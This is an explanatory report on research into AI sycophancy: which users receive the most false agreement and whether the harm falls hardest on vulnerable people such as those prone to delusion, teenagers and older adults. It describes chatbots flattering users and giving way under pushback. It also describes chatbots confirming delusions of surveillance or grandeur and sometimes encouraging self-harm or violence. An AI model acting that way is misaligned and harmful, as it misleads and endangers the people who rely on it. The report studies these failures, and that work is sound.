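Even if an assistant treated everyone equally, novices would still get more false agreement than experts. In the earlier example, the novice was wrong on 50 of 100 questions and the expert on 10. An assistant that agreed with 63.7% of wrong opinions, the average in this test, would give the novice about 32 false confirmations and the expert about 6.

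*Check My Work?* (2025) tested models on simulated students' questions and found that mentioning an answer could change a model's answer on as many as 10% to 20% of questions, typically to the one the student had mentioned. More capable models did this less, so students with weaker models may get more false agreement. However, *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* cites earlier research in which larger models were more sycophantic, so a better model may not be reliable protection.

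### Sad users and warm assistants

Companies often train assistants to sound friendly, and some companion apps are meant to feel like friends. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) tested whether warmth makes models less accurate. *Nature* published a later version in April 2026.

The researchers took 1,617 real conversations between people and chatbots and rewrote the chatbots' replies to be warmer without changing their content. They then trained five models on the rewritten conversations, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Meta's Llama. To check that the models had become warmer, they measured how much more likely the models' replies were to follow "The friend said" than "The stranger said".

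The original and warm versions then answered questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got 4% to 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. The warm models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average, with the largest increase in medicine (8.6 points). The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) reports an increase of 10 to 30 points, which probably describes the worst combinations of model and question, since the average increase was below 9 points for every task in the preprint.

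The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) gives the example of the claim that coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most models will respond that this is a hoax, but a warm one might respond that it's fascinating how coughing can sometimes bring relief.

The researchers also added a sentence about the user to each question, such as a statement of sadness or a wrong guess at the answer. The warm models' extra errors varied with what the user had said:

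| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 7 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Anger, happiness and expressions of closeness made no reliable difference. The figures are gaps between warm and original models, so they show that warmth reduces accuracy more for sad users than for others, not that sad users get worse answers from every assistant. The effects of sadness and false beliefs also don't simply add up. When the user had already stated a false belief, emotion raised the gap by only about one point, although that figure averages sadness with happiness and anger.

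Warmth seems to have caused the errors. When the researchers used the same conversations to train two of the models to sound cold, the cold versions did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models scored about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, with one exception, and refused harmful requests about as often. Instructing a model to be warm, rather than training it to be, produced smaller and less consistent drops in accuracy.

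Someone who uses a companion app because she is unhappy could therefore get more false agreement than a cheerful person who asks a plainer assistant the same question. If so, most of the extra flattery would go to the small group of users who account for most affective use. But the study included no real users, and people rarely mention that they are sad when they ask a trivia question. Companies may also train for warmth in ways that reduce accuracy less than the researchers' method did.

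### Relationship advice and pushback

In real conversations, how much an assistant flatters people depends heavily on the subject. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic, which makes Claude, sampled one million conversations from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Another AI model then judged whether Claude had been sycophantic, for example by praising an idea more than it deserved or giving way when challenged.

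Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Conversations about relationships made up 12% of the total, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones. In these, Claude often agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong, although it had heard only the user's account. It also helped some users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

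Claude was sycophantic twice as often toward users who pushed back as toward those who didn't (18% against 9%). Anthropic gives this as one reason for the high rate of sycophancy in relationship conversations, where 21% of users pushed back, compared with an average of 15% in other conversations.

The difference in how often users push back is too small to explain much by itself. If pushback raised the sycophancy rate from 9% to 18% on every subject, the rate would be about 10.9% in relationship conversations and about 10.4% in others. The actual gap is far wider, so either pushback has a much stronger effect in relationship conversations or something else about them encourages agreement. Anthropic suggests one possible reason, that Claude finds it harder to stay neutral when it hears only one side.

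Different kinds of people could draw flattery by pushing back on an assistant's answers. Confident users may object because they are sure they are right, and anxious users because they want reassurance. In one conversation, a user asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer after the user objected. The study didn't measure users' personalities, so it can't show who pushes back most.

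Anthropic then trained newer models on invented relationship conversations that imitated how users push back. It tested them on the beginnings of real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationships, and it also improved on other subjects. In the conversation about clingy messages, Opus 4.7 told the user that the texts themselves were not clingy, but it also pointed to the anxious thoughts the user had described throughout.

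Anthropic used its own model to judge its own product, and it concedes that other changes between versions may have caused the improvement. Still, the results suggest that a company can reduce the extra flattery once it knows which subjects draw it.

### What an assistant remembers

Many assistants store details about their users and draw on them in later conversations. Someone who talks to an assistant every day gives it more to store, so memory could make each conversation more flattering, adding to the exposure that comes from frequent use.

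For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) asked 38 American college students to use a chatbot for two weeks in place of their usual one. The students sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then condensed each student's conversations into a short profile like those that assistants store.

The researchers wrote ten requests for advice, each ending with a question such as "Was I wrong?", based on forum posts where the community had blamed the poster. Five models answered the requests without background, with the student's full conversation or with the student's profile. The researchers counted a reply as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the user had done something wrong.

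| Model | Sycophantic replies with no background | Change with full conversation (points) | Change with stored profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No reliable change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No reliable change | No reliable change |

The profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which may explain why it usually had more effect than the conversation it summarised. But some of the increase had nothing to do with the user, since Llama 4 Scout's rate rose by 15 points and Gemini's by 9 when the researchers put unrelated conversations before the request. A longer context alone may therefore make some models more agreeable, which would also affect people in long conversations.

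GPT 5.1's results show that memory doesn't always increase flattery. The researchers couldn't test the memory features of commercial assistants directly, so they built their own profiles. Their main comparison was between having a profile and having none, which doesn't show whether a year of daily use produces more flattery than two weeks.

The evidence on demographic groups is mixed. The students' gender and politics made no reliable difference, but with only 38 students, the researchers could easily have missed a sizeable one. Jain and colleagues note that Cheng and colleagues found less sycophancy when the person asking for advice was male. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* also cites a test in which models were particularly sycophantic towards invented users described as Hispanic.

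A second kind of sycophancy, echoing a user's political views, did depend on the individual. The researchers asked two models to explain policies on subjects such as abortion and taxes, and students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views. Background on a student improved the match only when the model could work out the student's politics, and then by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. People who reveal their opinions as they chat may therefore get answers closer to their own views.

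### Advisers and debating partners

Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, found that the effect of personal information depends on the assistant's role. They made up 500 users by randomly combining traits such as age, education, intelligence and personality. Nine models then replied to the same messages with and without a description of one of these users. Another model compared the two replies and picked the one that showed more of a given quality. If it picked the reply written with the description 50% of the time, the description made no difference.

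| Situation | Quality compared | Share of comparisons in which the personalised reply showed more of it |
|---|---|---|
| Personal advice | Emotional validation | 66% |
| Personal advice | Acceptance of the user's view of the problem | 27% |
| Judging a quarrel | Emotional validation | 64% |
| Judging a quarrel | Acceptance of the user's view of the problem | 51% |
| Debate | Openness to the user's opinion | 70% |

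When giving advice, the models were more comforting if they had information about the user, but also more likely to question how the user saw their problems. In a debate, they conceded more to users they had information about. Even a bare list of demographic details made the one model tested for this more open to the user's opinion, while neutral text had no effect.

Kelley and Riedl found that a description of the user had no consistent effect on how models assigned blame in quarrels. This seems to conflict with the results of Jain and colleagues, whose user profiles made several models less likely to suggest that the user was at fault. The two teams mostly tested different models. Kelley and Riedl also gave no instruction to personalise, and their random descriptions contained nothing a real person had said. An assistant that draws on real conversations and has instructions to use them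 is closer to what Jain and colleagues tested.

In Kelley and Riedl's debates, invented users whose descriptions suggested that they preferred validation got replies that were more open to their opinions, whether they agreed or disagreed with the model. If assistants treat real people the same way, people who seek approval will get more flattery without asking for it. But the researchers inferred the preference from an invented description, and a real person's wish for approval may be much harder to detect.

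Kelley and Riedl also had one model defend a position through ten rounds of objections. It gave way more often in later rounds and when the objector argued from personal experience, but information about the objector's traits made no reliable difference. The results were similar when the model was supporting a long-term goal and the user kept pressing for something more immediately appealing. People who confide a lot in an assistant could therefore find it easier to persuade, although in this test a second model played the user.

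### Apps and languages

People also meet different amounts of sycophancy from the same models depending on how they reach them. Most people use an app or website, while programmers can send messages to a model directly through a software interface (API). *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* compared the two routes using 57,000 model replies to forum posts about personal conflicts. It measured how often the replies validated users, softened criticism, accepted the user's view of events and sided with whichever party was asking.

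| Model | Sycophantic replies through the app | Sycophantic replies through direct access |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |

Three of the four models were more sycophantic in their apps than through direct access, so people without technical skills would meet more sycophancy than programmers. The companies may add hidden instructions that make their apps friendlier, but the study couldn't test this. DeepSeek showed the opposite pattern, mainly because of quarrels that the researchers presented once from each side. It cleared both parties in 82.3% of these pairs through direct access, but in only 43.0% through the app.

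Some of these replies may just be polite, since softened criticism is sometimes appropriate. The difference still matters for interpreting other research, because 96% of the 113 studies in a review the paper cites tested models mainly through direct access. Those studies may understate how much sycophancy ordinary users encounter.

Language may matter even more. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, tested six models in 38 languages, which they sorted by how much text exists for training. They didn't ask the models to write anything. For each message, they prepared one reply that agreed with the user and one that refused or disagreed, and scored each reply by how probable the model found it:

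$$\text{score} = \frac{\log p_1 + \log p_2 + \dots + \log p_N}{N}$$

Here *N* is the number of pieces of text (tokens) in the reply, $p_1$ is the probability the model gives the first piece after reading the message, $p_2$ is the probability it gives the second piece after reading the message and the first piece, and so on. Dividing by *N* stops a long reply from scoring lower just because it is long. If the agreeing reply scored higher, the researchers counted the model as sycophantic.

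All six models were more sycophantic in languages they had barely been trained on, such as Khmer, Lao and Burmese, than in well-covered ones such as Spanish and Chinese. The gap ranged from 11.1 to 36.4 percentage points and was about as large for dangerous subjects as for harmless ones. Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M, which their makers had trained with particular languages in mind, were about as sycophantic in less-covered languages such as Hindi and Tamil as in the best-covered ones. But both were much more sycophantic in Khmer, Lao and Burmese, so the cause seems to be too little training in a language.

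Part of the gap may come from confusion. A model that understood nothing would pick the agreeing reply about half the time, so a rate that rises towards 50% could mean the model is guessing. Guessing alone is unlikely to explain why some models agreed with dangerous messages more than 70% of the time in the barely covered languages. But the method can't rule out that a model preferred a reply because its words are more common.

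*Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) partly avoids this problem by counting only questions that a model first answered correctly and then got wrong under pressure. It found no common pattern across three models. A Qwen model gave way most in English (64% on one set of questions) and least in Japanese (10%), although its accuracy was also highest in English and lowest in Japanese. A Llama model gave way often in every language, while a GPT model gave way much less often, at similar rates across languages.

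The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because a model that can answer few questions correctly in Khmer has few correct answers to abandon. But *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* gives reason to doubt that English speakers always get the most candid replies. For some users, the model they use may matter more than the language they write in.

### Fitting flattery to the user

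Most of this research treats extra sycophancy as a fault to remove, but LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* describes a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to study whether some people might do better with more of it. Sinan Aral, Raphaël Raux and Rui Zuo distinguish numerical sycophancy, in which the assistant shifts its answer towards the user's belief, from verbal sycophancy, which is flattery, reassurance and a pleasant tone.

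Suppose a seller thinks her house is worth $400,000 and the evidence points to $300,000. An assistant that says $350,000 is being numerically sycophantic, while one that praises her research and then says $300,000 is being only verbally sycophantic.

The team is first measuring both kinds of sycophancy in leading models. It will then observe how far people's opinions shift when they use assistants with different levels of sycophancy, and finally test whether their decisions get better or worse. The team randomly assigns people and varies both kinds in the assistant's answers. It also asks them how confident they are at the start and how much flattery they notice.

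Flattering some people more than others might help, because people can trust AI too little as well as too much. Someone who dismisses good advice because it sounds harsh might accept it from a kinder assistant. Zuo and Raux suggest that a new employee who lacks confidence might gain from encouragement, while an experienced manager might trust a blunter assistant more. By the same reasoning, someone who relies on AI too much might need less flattery. The experiments are still under way, so these are hypotheses.

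The political experiments described earlier give the idea some support, because one-sided facts changed people's attitudes while praise mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. Kelley and Riedl's results for personal advice are also encouraging, since the models both comforted and challenged users more. The warmth experiments are evidence against it, because the models became less accurate even though Ibrahim and colleagues changed only the style of the training replies.

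Choosing the right amount for each person would also be hard. The assistant would need to know who lacks confidence, and Jain and colleagues found that giving models a profile of the user often made them more agreeable. A setting that users control would avoid this, but people might not choose what helps them most. Most of Ibrahim and colleagues' earlier participants preferred the flattering assistant among the three they tried.

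If the MIT researchers include an assistant that encourages people but keeps its facts correct, they could learn what encouragement does on its own. That still wouldn't show whether a company can train an assistant to be encouraging without making it less accurate.

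## Is the harm greatest for people who most need to be corrected?

If an assistant tells a seller that her house is worth more than it is, she will find out when nobody makes an offer and can lower the price. If an assistant tells a man that his neighbours are probably spying on him, he may stop sleeping, confront them or move away. He would lose far more than the seller even if both believed the assistant equally. Others who are prone to delusions or in crisis may have as much to lose, as may adolescents and older adults.

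### People prone to delusions

Psychiatrists define a delusion as a belief that a person keeps despite contrary evidence. *Chatbots and delusions* describes how flattery might encourage one. A user prone to psychosis, a state in which people lose touch with reality, mentions a slightly odd idea. The chatbot supports it, so the user goes a little further, and the chatbot supports that too. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* points out that a therapist would combine support with gentle confrontation. It also notes that patients in earlier decades believed that radio or television was sending them messages. Some people whose delusions now involve a chatbot might therefore have had delusions anyway, but a chatbot, unlike a radio or television, can reply that they are right.

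Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied the conversations of people who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. They recruited participants through a publicly advertised survey and the Human Line Project, a non-profit for people emotionally harmed by AI, and journalists referred a few others. After they excluded logs that were not in English, were hard to process or showed no sign of delusions, 19 people and 391,562 messages remained.

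The team, which included a psychiatrist, read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes, such as "the user expresses suicidal thoughts" and "the chatbot claims to be sentient". They then used one of Google's Gemini models to score from 0 to 10 how well each code fitted every message, with the three previous messages as context. For most codes, a score of at least 7 counted as a match. The researchers checked 560 messages, and the model's results matched their majority verdict 78% of the time. After allowing for chance, agreement between the model and the researchers was almost as high as agreement among the researchers.

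The chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5% of their messages. One told a user that his idea was the kind that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP". Moore and colleagues report in one place that more than 70% of all chatbot messages were sycophantic, and in another that more than 80% were. Both figures include messages that merely summarised what the user had said, which a good listener also does, so the 37.5% figure is more informative.

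The chatbots often handled crises badly. In 69 messages, users wrote about suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged it or pointed to outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in 10%. One participant died by suicide during a conversation with a chatbot. In 82 messages, users wrote about harming others. Moore and colleagues report twice that the chatbots encouraged these thoughts in a third of cases, but they also give a figure of 17%. The 17% may be a mistake, because they report that the chatbots discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases.

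These logs are good evidence of what chatbots wrote to people who became deluded, but weak evidence of who is at risk. Suppose that 12 of the 19 participants had lived alone. That would suggest living alone is a risk factor if 20% of all heavy users lived alone, but not if 63% did. Moore and colleagues had no comparison group or official diagnoses, and they had demographic details for only four participants. They also didn't apply their codes to ordinary conversations, so it is unclear how unusual the 37.5% is. Recruitment probably missed people who still believe what a chatbot told them, since they have no reason to report harm.

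### Who had been ill before

Medical records can show more about people's earlier health. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at a medical centre in Nashville, Tennessee. They looked for patients with a psychotic disorder whose notes mentioned AI between December 2022 and April 2026. According to the notes, chatbot use had worsened the psychosis in 28 patients, about one in 7,700 of those whose records were searched.

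| Among the 28 patients | Number |
|---|---|
| Had a history of psychiatric medication | 25 |
| Had a history of outpatient treatment | 24 |
| Had been in a psychiatric hospital before | 16 |
| Were in their first psychotic episode | 17 |
| Chatbot use amplified symptoms they already had | 18 |
| Chatbot use set off symptoms in a previously healthy person | 3 |

Most of these patients had needed mental health care before, as expected in a database of mental health patients. Their histories didn't differ reliably from those of 17 other patients with psychosis who had used AI harmlessly, for example to find recipes. The clearest difference was that 61% of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 18% of the other group. So the risk may be greatest early in the illness, before diagnosis, and a warning aimed at people with a known psychotic disorder would come too late for many.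 Another possible explanation is that clinicians ask more about recent habits when they meet a patient for the first time.

The true number of cases could be higher, because clinicians record chatbot use only if it comes up, or lower, because the notes can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. Bergson and colleagues found that 24 of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and they note that this model became known for sycophancy. But the number of chatbot users was also growing.

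Danish researchers found a similar pattern in the records of about 54,000 psychiatric patients. The notes of 38 patients suggested that a chatbot might have harmed them, including 11 with delusions. Another 32 seemed to use chatbots constructively, such as for company or to learn about their illness. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who worked on the study, argues in Aarhus University's *New research* that chatbots are risky for people with severe mental illness such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder.

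Individual cases usually involve several possible causes. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old in treatment for a first psychotic episode who improved little and began spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. The chatbot may have undermined his treatment, or his illness may have led him to withdraw. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the clinicians treated the chatbot as one of several interacting factors, not the main cause. According to the review *Characterizing the spiral*, no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion.

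### What psychologists have noticed

In April 2026, the American Psychological Association surveyed licensed US psychologists about their patients' use of chatbots. Among those whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots, 68% had noticed that patients felt supported or validated, 41% said patients used chatbots to reinforce healthy coping skills, 36% said patients were becoming dependent on one, and 15% said patients were developing distorted thinking or delusions, according to the association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals*.

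These are percentages of psychologists, not of patients. If each psychologist had ten patients who regularly talked to chatbots, and 1.6% of such patients developed distorted thinking, about 15% of psychologists would have seen at least one case. The survey is therefore compatible with serious problems being rare, even among people in therapy.

The survey may also overstate how many psychologists have seen problems. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists warn of a sycophancy trap*, reports that 1,242 of 19,727 eligible psychologists (6.3%) completed it, and those who had seen a troubling case may have been more willing to respond. But the survey also missed everyone who uses a chatbot instead of seeing a psychologist.

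### Vulnerable users in ordinary conversations

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by starting with conversations instead of harm. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic. The team looked for signs that a conversation could disempower the user, meaning it could leave them with false beliefs or with value judgements that aren't really their own, or lead them to act against their values.

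One Claude model filtered out conversations that clearly posed no such risk, like purely technical ones, and a more capable one rated the rest. "Reality distortion potential" was rated severe if Claude confirmed delusional beliefs or gave the user invented information. Vulnerability was rated severe if, for example, the user seemed to be in an acute crisis. The ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels, so a moderate case could easily be rated severe.

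| Sign in the conversation | Share of conversations | Number per 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential for reality distortion | 0.076% | 76,000 |
| Severe vulnerability | About 0.3% | About 300,000 |
| User seemed to have adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | 48,000 |
| User seemed to have taken an action that wasn't true to their values | 0.018% | 18,000 |

Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for disempowerment in about 8% of Claude conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in fewer than 1% of those about software development. Rates may differ for other assistants, because about 40% of the Claude conversations concerned software, where the risk was lowest. Sharma and colleagues chose 100 million as a cautious guess at how many conversations a large chatbot has each day.

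Sycophantic validation was the most common way in which Claude could distort a user's view of reality, and outright fabrication was rare. In the worst cases, Claude used emphatic words such as "CONFIRMED" to tell users that they were prophets or the targets of organised surveillance. Users typically sought validation, received it and built on it. Some went on to end relationships or confront the supposed conspirators, and most of those who had adopted a distorted belief showed no regret.

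Conversations with users who seemed more vulnerable more often had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Among conversations with that potential, those with more vulnerable users also more often contained signs that the harm had happened. This pattern is the most direct evidence that harm concentrates among people who need correction, but part of it may come from the method, because the same model judged vulnerability and distortion from the same text. If a user writes that the secret services have bugged her flat, she will seem vulnerable and any agreement from Claude will count as distortion, whereas a stable user asking about a spreadsheet expresses no delusion that Claude could confirm.

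Severe harm is also far from inevitable for vulnerable people. Severe vulnerability was about four times as common as severe reality distortion, so even if every severely distorting conversation had involved a severely vulnerable user, more than three-quarters of conversations with such users would have been free of severe distortion.

Sharma and colleagues counted conversations, not people, so one person who returned to the same fear every night could account for many of them. They couldn't tell whether vulnerable people were more easily persuaded or had more conversations in which there was something dangerous to agree with. The second possibility would make them similar to novices, who get more false agreement because they start out wrong more often. Vulnerable people may also get worse answers, if assistants become less accurate with users who say they are sad, as the models trained to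 be warm did.

In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of approving ratings than average. If companies train models on such ratings, the preferences of people who are losing touch with reality could influence how the models respond to everyone else.

### Adolescents

The surveys don't clearly show that teenagers turn to chatbots for comfort much more than adults do, as adults often assume. Science News' *More young people are looking to AI chatbots for mental health help* reports that nearly one in five people aged 12 to 21, an estimated 8 million, had used a chatbot when they felt stressed, angry or sad. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) cites a survey of almost 11,000 people aged 13 to 17, and Moore and colleagues summarise surveys of teenagers and adults in the United States.

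| Age group | Use of chatbots or AI | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 to 21 | Help when stressed, angry or sad | Nearly 20% | Science News |
| 13 to 17 | Mental health support | 25% | Aquilina |
| US teenagers | Emotional support | 13% | Moore and colleagues |
| US adults | Mental health | 24% | Moore and colleagues |
| US teenagers | Regular companionship | 52% | Moore and colleagues |
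| US adults | Social companionship | 16% | Moore and colleagues |

Teenagers are ahead only on companionship, and even that gap may be partly due to wording, because the surveys asked different questions. "Regular companionship" could include a teenager who jokes with an invented character after school.

*I am here for you* (2025) gives some evidence about which adolescents like a friendly chatbot most. In the experiment, 284 young people aged 11 to 15 and their parents read two transcripts in which a chatbot responded to the same everyday social problem. One chatbot spoke as a friend would, in the first person and with expressions of commitment. The other said plainly that it wasn't human and gave only information.

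Adolescents preferred the friendly chatbot more often than the plain one. They found it more likable, more trustworthy and emotionally closer, although they considered the two about equally helpful. Parents were more likely than their children to prefer the plain chatbot. Adolescents who preferred the friendly chatbot had poorer relationships with family and friends, and more stress and anxiety, than those who preferred the plain one or liked both.

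These results concern choice, so they suggest that troubled adolescents may seek out warm chatbots and spend more time with them, but not that a warm reply changes their beliefs more. The friendly chatbot wasn't necessarily sycophantic, since a friend can disagree. The adolescents also only read transcripts. The difference between parents and children may have little to do with age, because parents may have been thinking about what was good for their child. To test whether flattery affects teenagers and adults differently, researchers would have to give both groups the same flattering replies and measure how much each group's opinions changed. The large experiments on flattery described earlier recruited only adults.

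Being wrongly affirmed could harm a teenager more than an adult, even if both respond in the same way. Aquilina describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents took her to hospital with delusions of grandeur and hallucinations. They had found thousands of messages between her and a chatbot, going back three months. The chatbot had falsely told her that someone she liked felt the same way, and when she asked about past lives, its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also had a mild fever and had not slept for a week, either of which might have contributed.

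The girl was still young enough to depend on adults to notice that something was wrong, and the adults in her life noticed only after they confiscated her phone. Some companies now limit what minors can do. Character.AI, for example, announced in 2025 that it would end open-ended role play for users under 18, after press reports about a 14-year-old user who had died by suicide. Such a rule reduces exposure to flattery, which can help even if teenagers are no more susceptible than adults.

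### Older adults

Few older people appear in the evidence on delusions. The 28 patients in Bergson and colleagues' study had a median age of 27.5, and the oldest was 66. The four participants who gave Moore and colleagues their ages were between 30 and 55. But psychosis often begins in early adulthood, and psychiatric records would rarely capture the mistakes an older person might make. A retiree who stops taking a heart drug because an assistant praised her reasoning would be more likely to see a cardiologist than a psychiatrist.

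The experiments on quarrels found no reliable sign that age changed the effect of flattery, but they probably included few very old people. The narcissism study, which used a helpful robot, recruited only older adults, so it can't show whether they respond more strongly than younger people.

The case for greater harm in old age therefore depends mostly on how hard it is to recover from a mistake. A 70-year-old who loses her savings on an investment that an assistant praised may have no future wages to replace them, whereas a 30-year-old has decades of wages ahead.

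### Rare severe harm and widespread small harm

This evidence supports two views of where most of the harm lies. One is that sycophancy does little to most people but contributes to catastrophe for a few, such as those in the logs that Moore and colleagues studied. The other is that it mainly makes hundreds of millions of people slightly more certain that they are right and slightly less inclined to apologise, as the experiments on ordinary adults suggest.

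The following calculation uses invented numbers to compare the two. Suppose that 100 million people use a flattering assistant for a year. A share *p* of them suffer severe harm, each losing *H* days of normal life, and everyone else loses *h* days through slightly worse decisions and relationships. The total loss is

$$\text{total} = 100{,}000{,}000 \times \left[\,pH + (1-p)h\,\right]$$

Let *H* be 300 days, roughly what a long psychotic episode and recovery might take.

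| Scenario | Severe cases (*p*) | Loss for everyone else (*h*) | Days lost to severe harm | Days lost to small harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 days (14 minutes) | 3 million | 1 million |
| B | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 days (2.4 hours) | 3 million | 10 million |
| C | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 days (2.4 hours) | 30 million | 10 million |

Severe harm makes up three-quarters of the total in scenarios A and C, while small harm makes up more than three-quarters in scenario B. If one user in 10,000 is severely harmed, the two kinds of harm add up to the same total when everyone else loses about 43 minutes a year.

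No experiment can directly measure a loss this small. In the three-week trial, flattery lowered people's satisfaction with their social lives by about 3% of the scale's range. If even a hundredth of that carried over into life in general for a year, the loss would be worth nearly three hours, and small harm would dominate as in scenario B. But that result was exploratory, and ordinary users may have far fewer personal conversations than the trial required. For many people, the useful information in an assistant's replies could also outweigh the harm from the flattery, which would make *h* negative.

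The share of severe cases is just as uncertain. Bergson and colleagues' figure of one in 7,700 is a share of mental health patients, not of chatbot users. They compare it with OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of its weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. That would be 560,000 of 800 million weekly users, but many of them would have been ill without ChatGPT. If flattery had caused one in seven of these cases, the share of users severely harmed would match scenario A or B, and if it had caused all of them, the share would be close to scenario C.

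Adding up days is also open to a moral objection. Many people would deny that any number of barely noticeable lost minutes could outweigh one person's psychosis or death. On that view, severe cases deserve priority whatever the totals are. But the small harms can also fall on people who never chose to use an assistant, such as a friend who never gets an apology.

If severe harm matters most, companies might try to detect people in crisis and treat them differently, but this is hard to do accurately. When Moore and colleagues checked the messages their model labelled as violent thoughts, only 82 of 133 fitted the description. For suicidal thoughts, 69 of 81 did. They also found that many participants went through repeated crises while messaging, which suggests that giving people a crisis line's number may not be enough.

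Small shifts could also produce some of the severe cases. Suppose that people's tendency to suspect others follows a bell curve, and that those more than three standard deviations above average become delusional. About 13.5 people in 10,000 are past that point. If flattery moved everyone by only a tenth of a standard deviation, the number would rise 38%, to 18.7, even though everyone was equally susceptible to flattery. The new cases would all be people who had been close to the threshold. Reversing the shift for everyone would protect them, including those no detection system had flagged.
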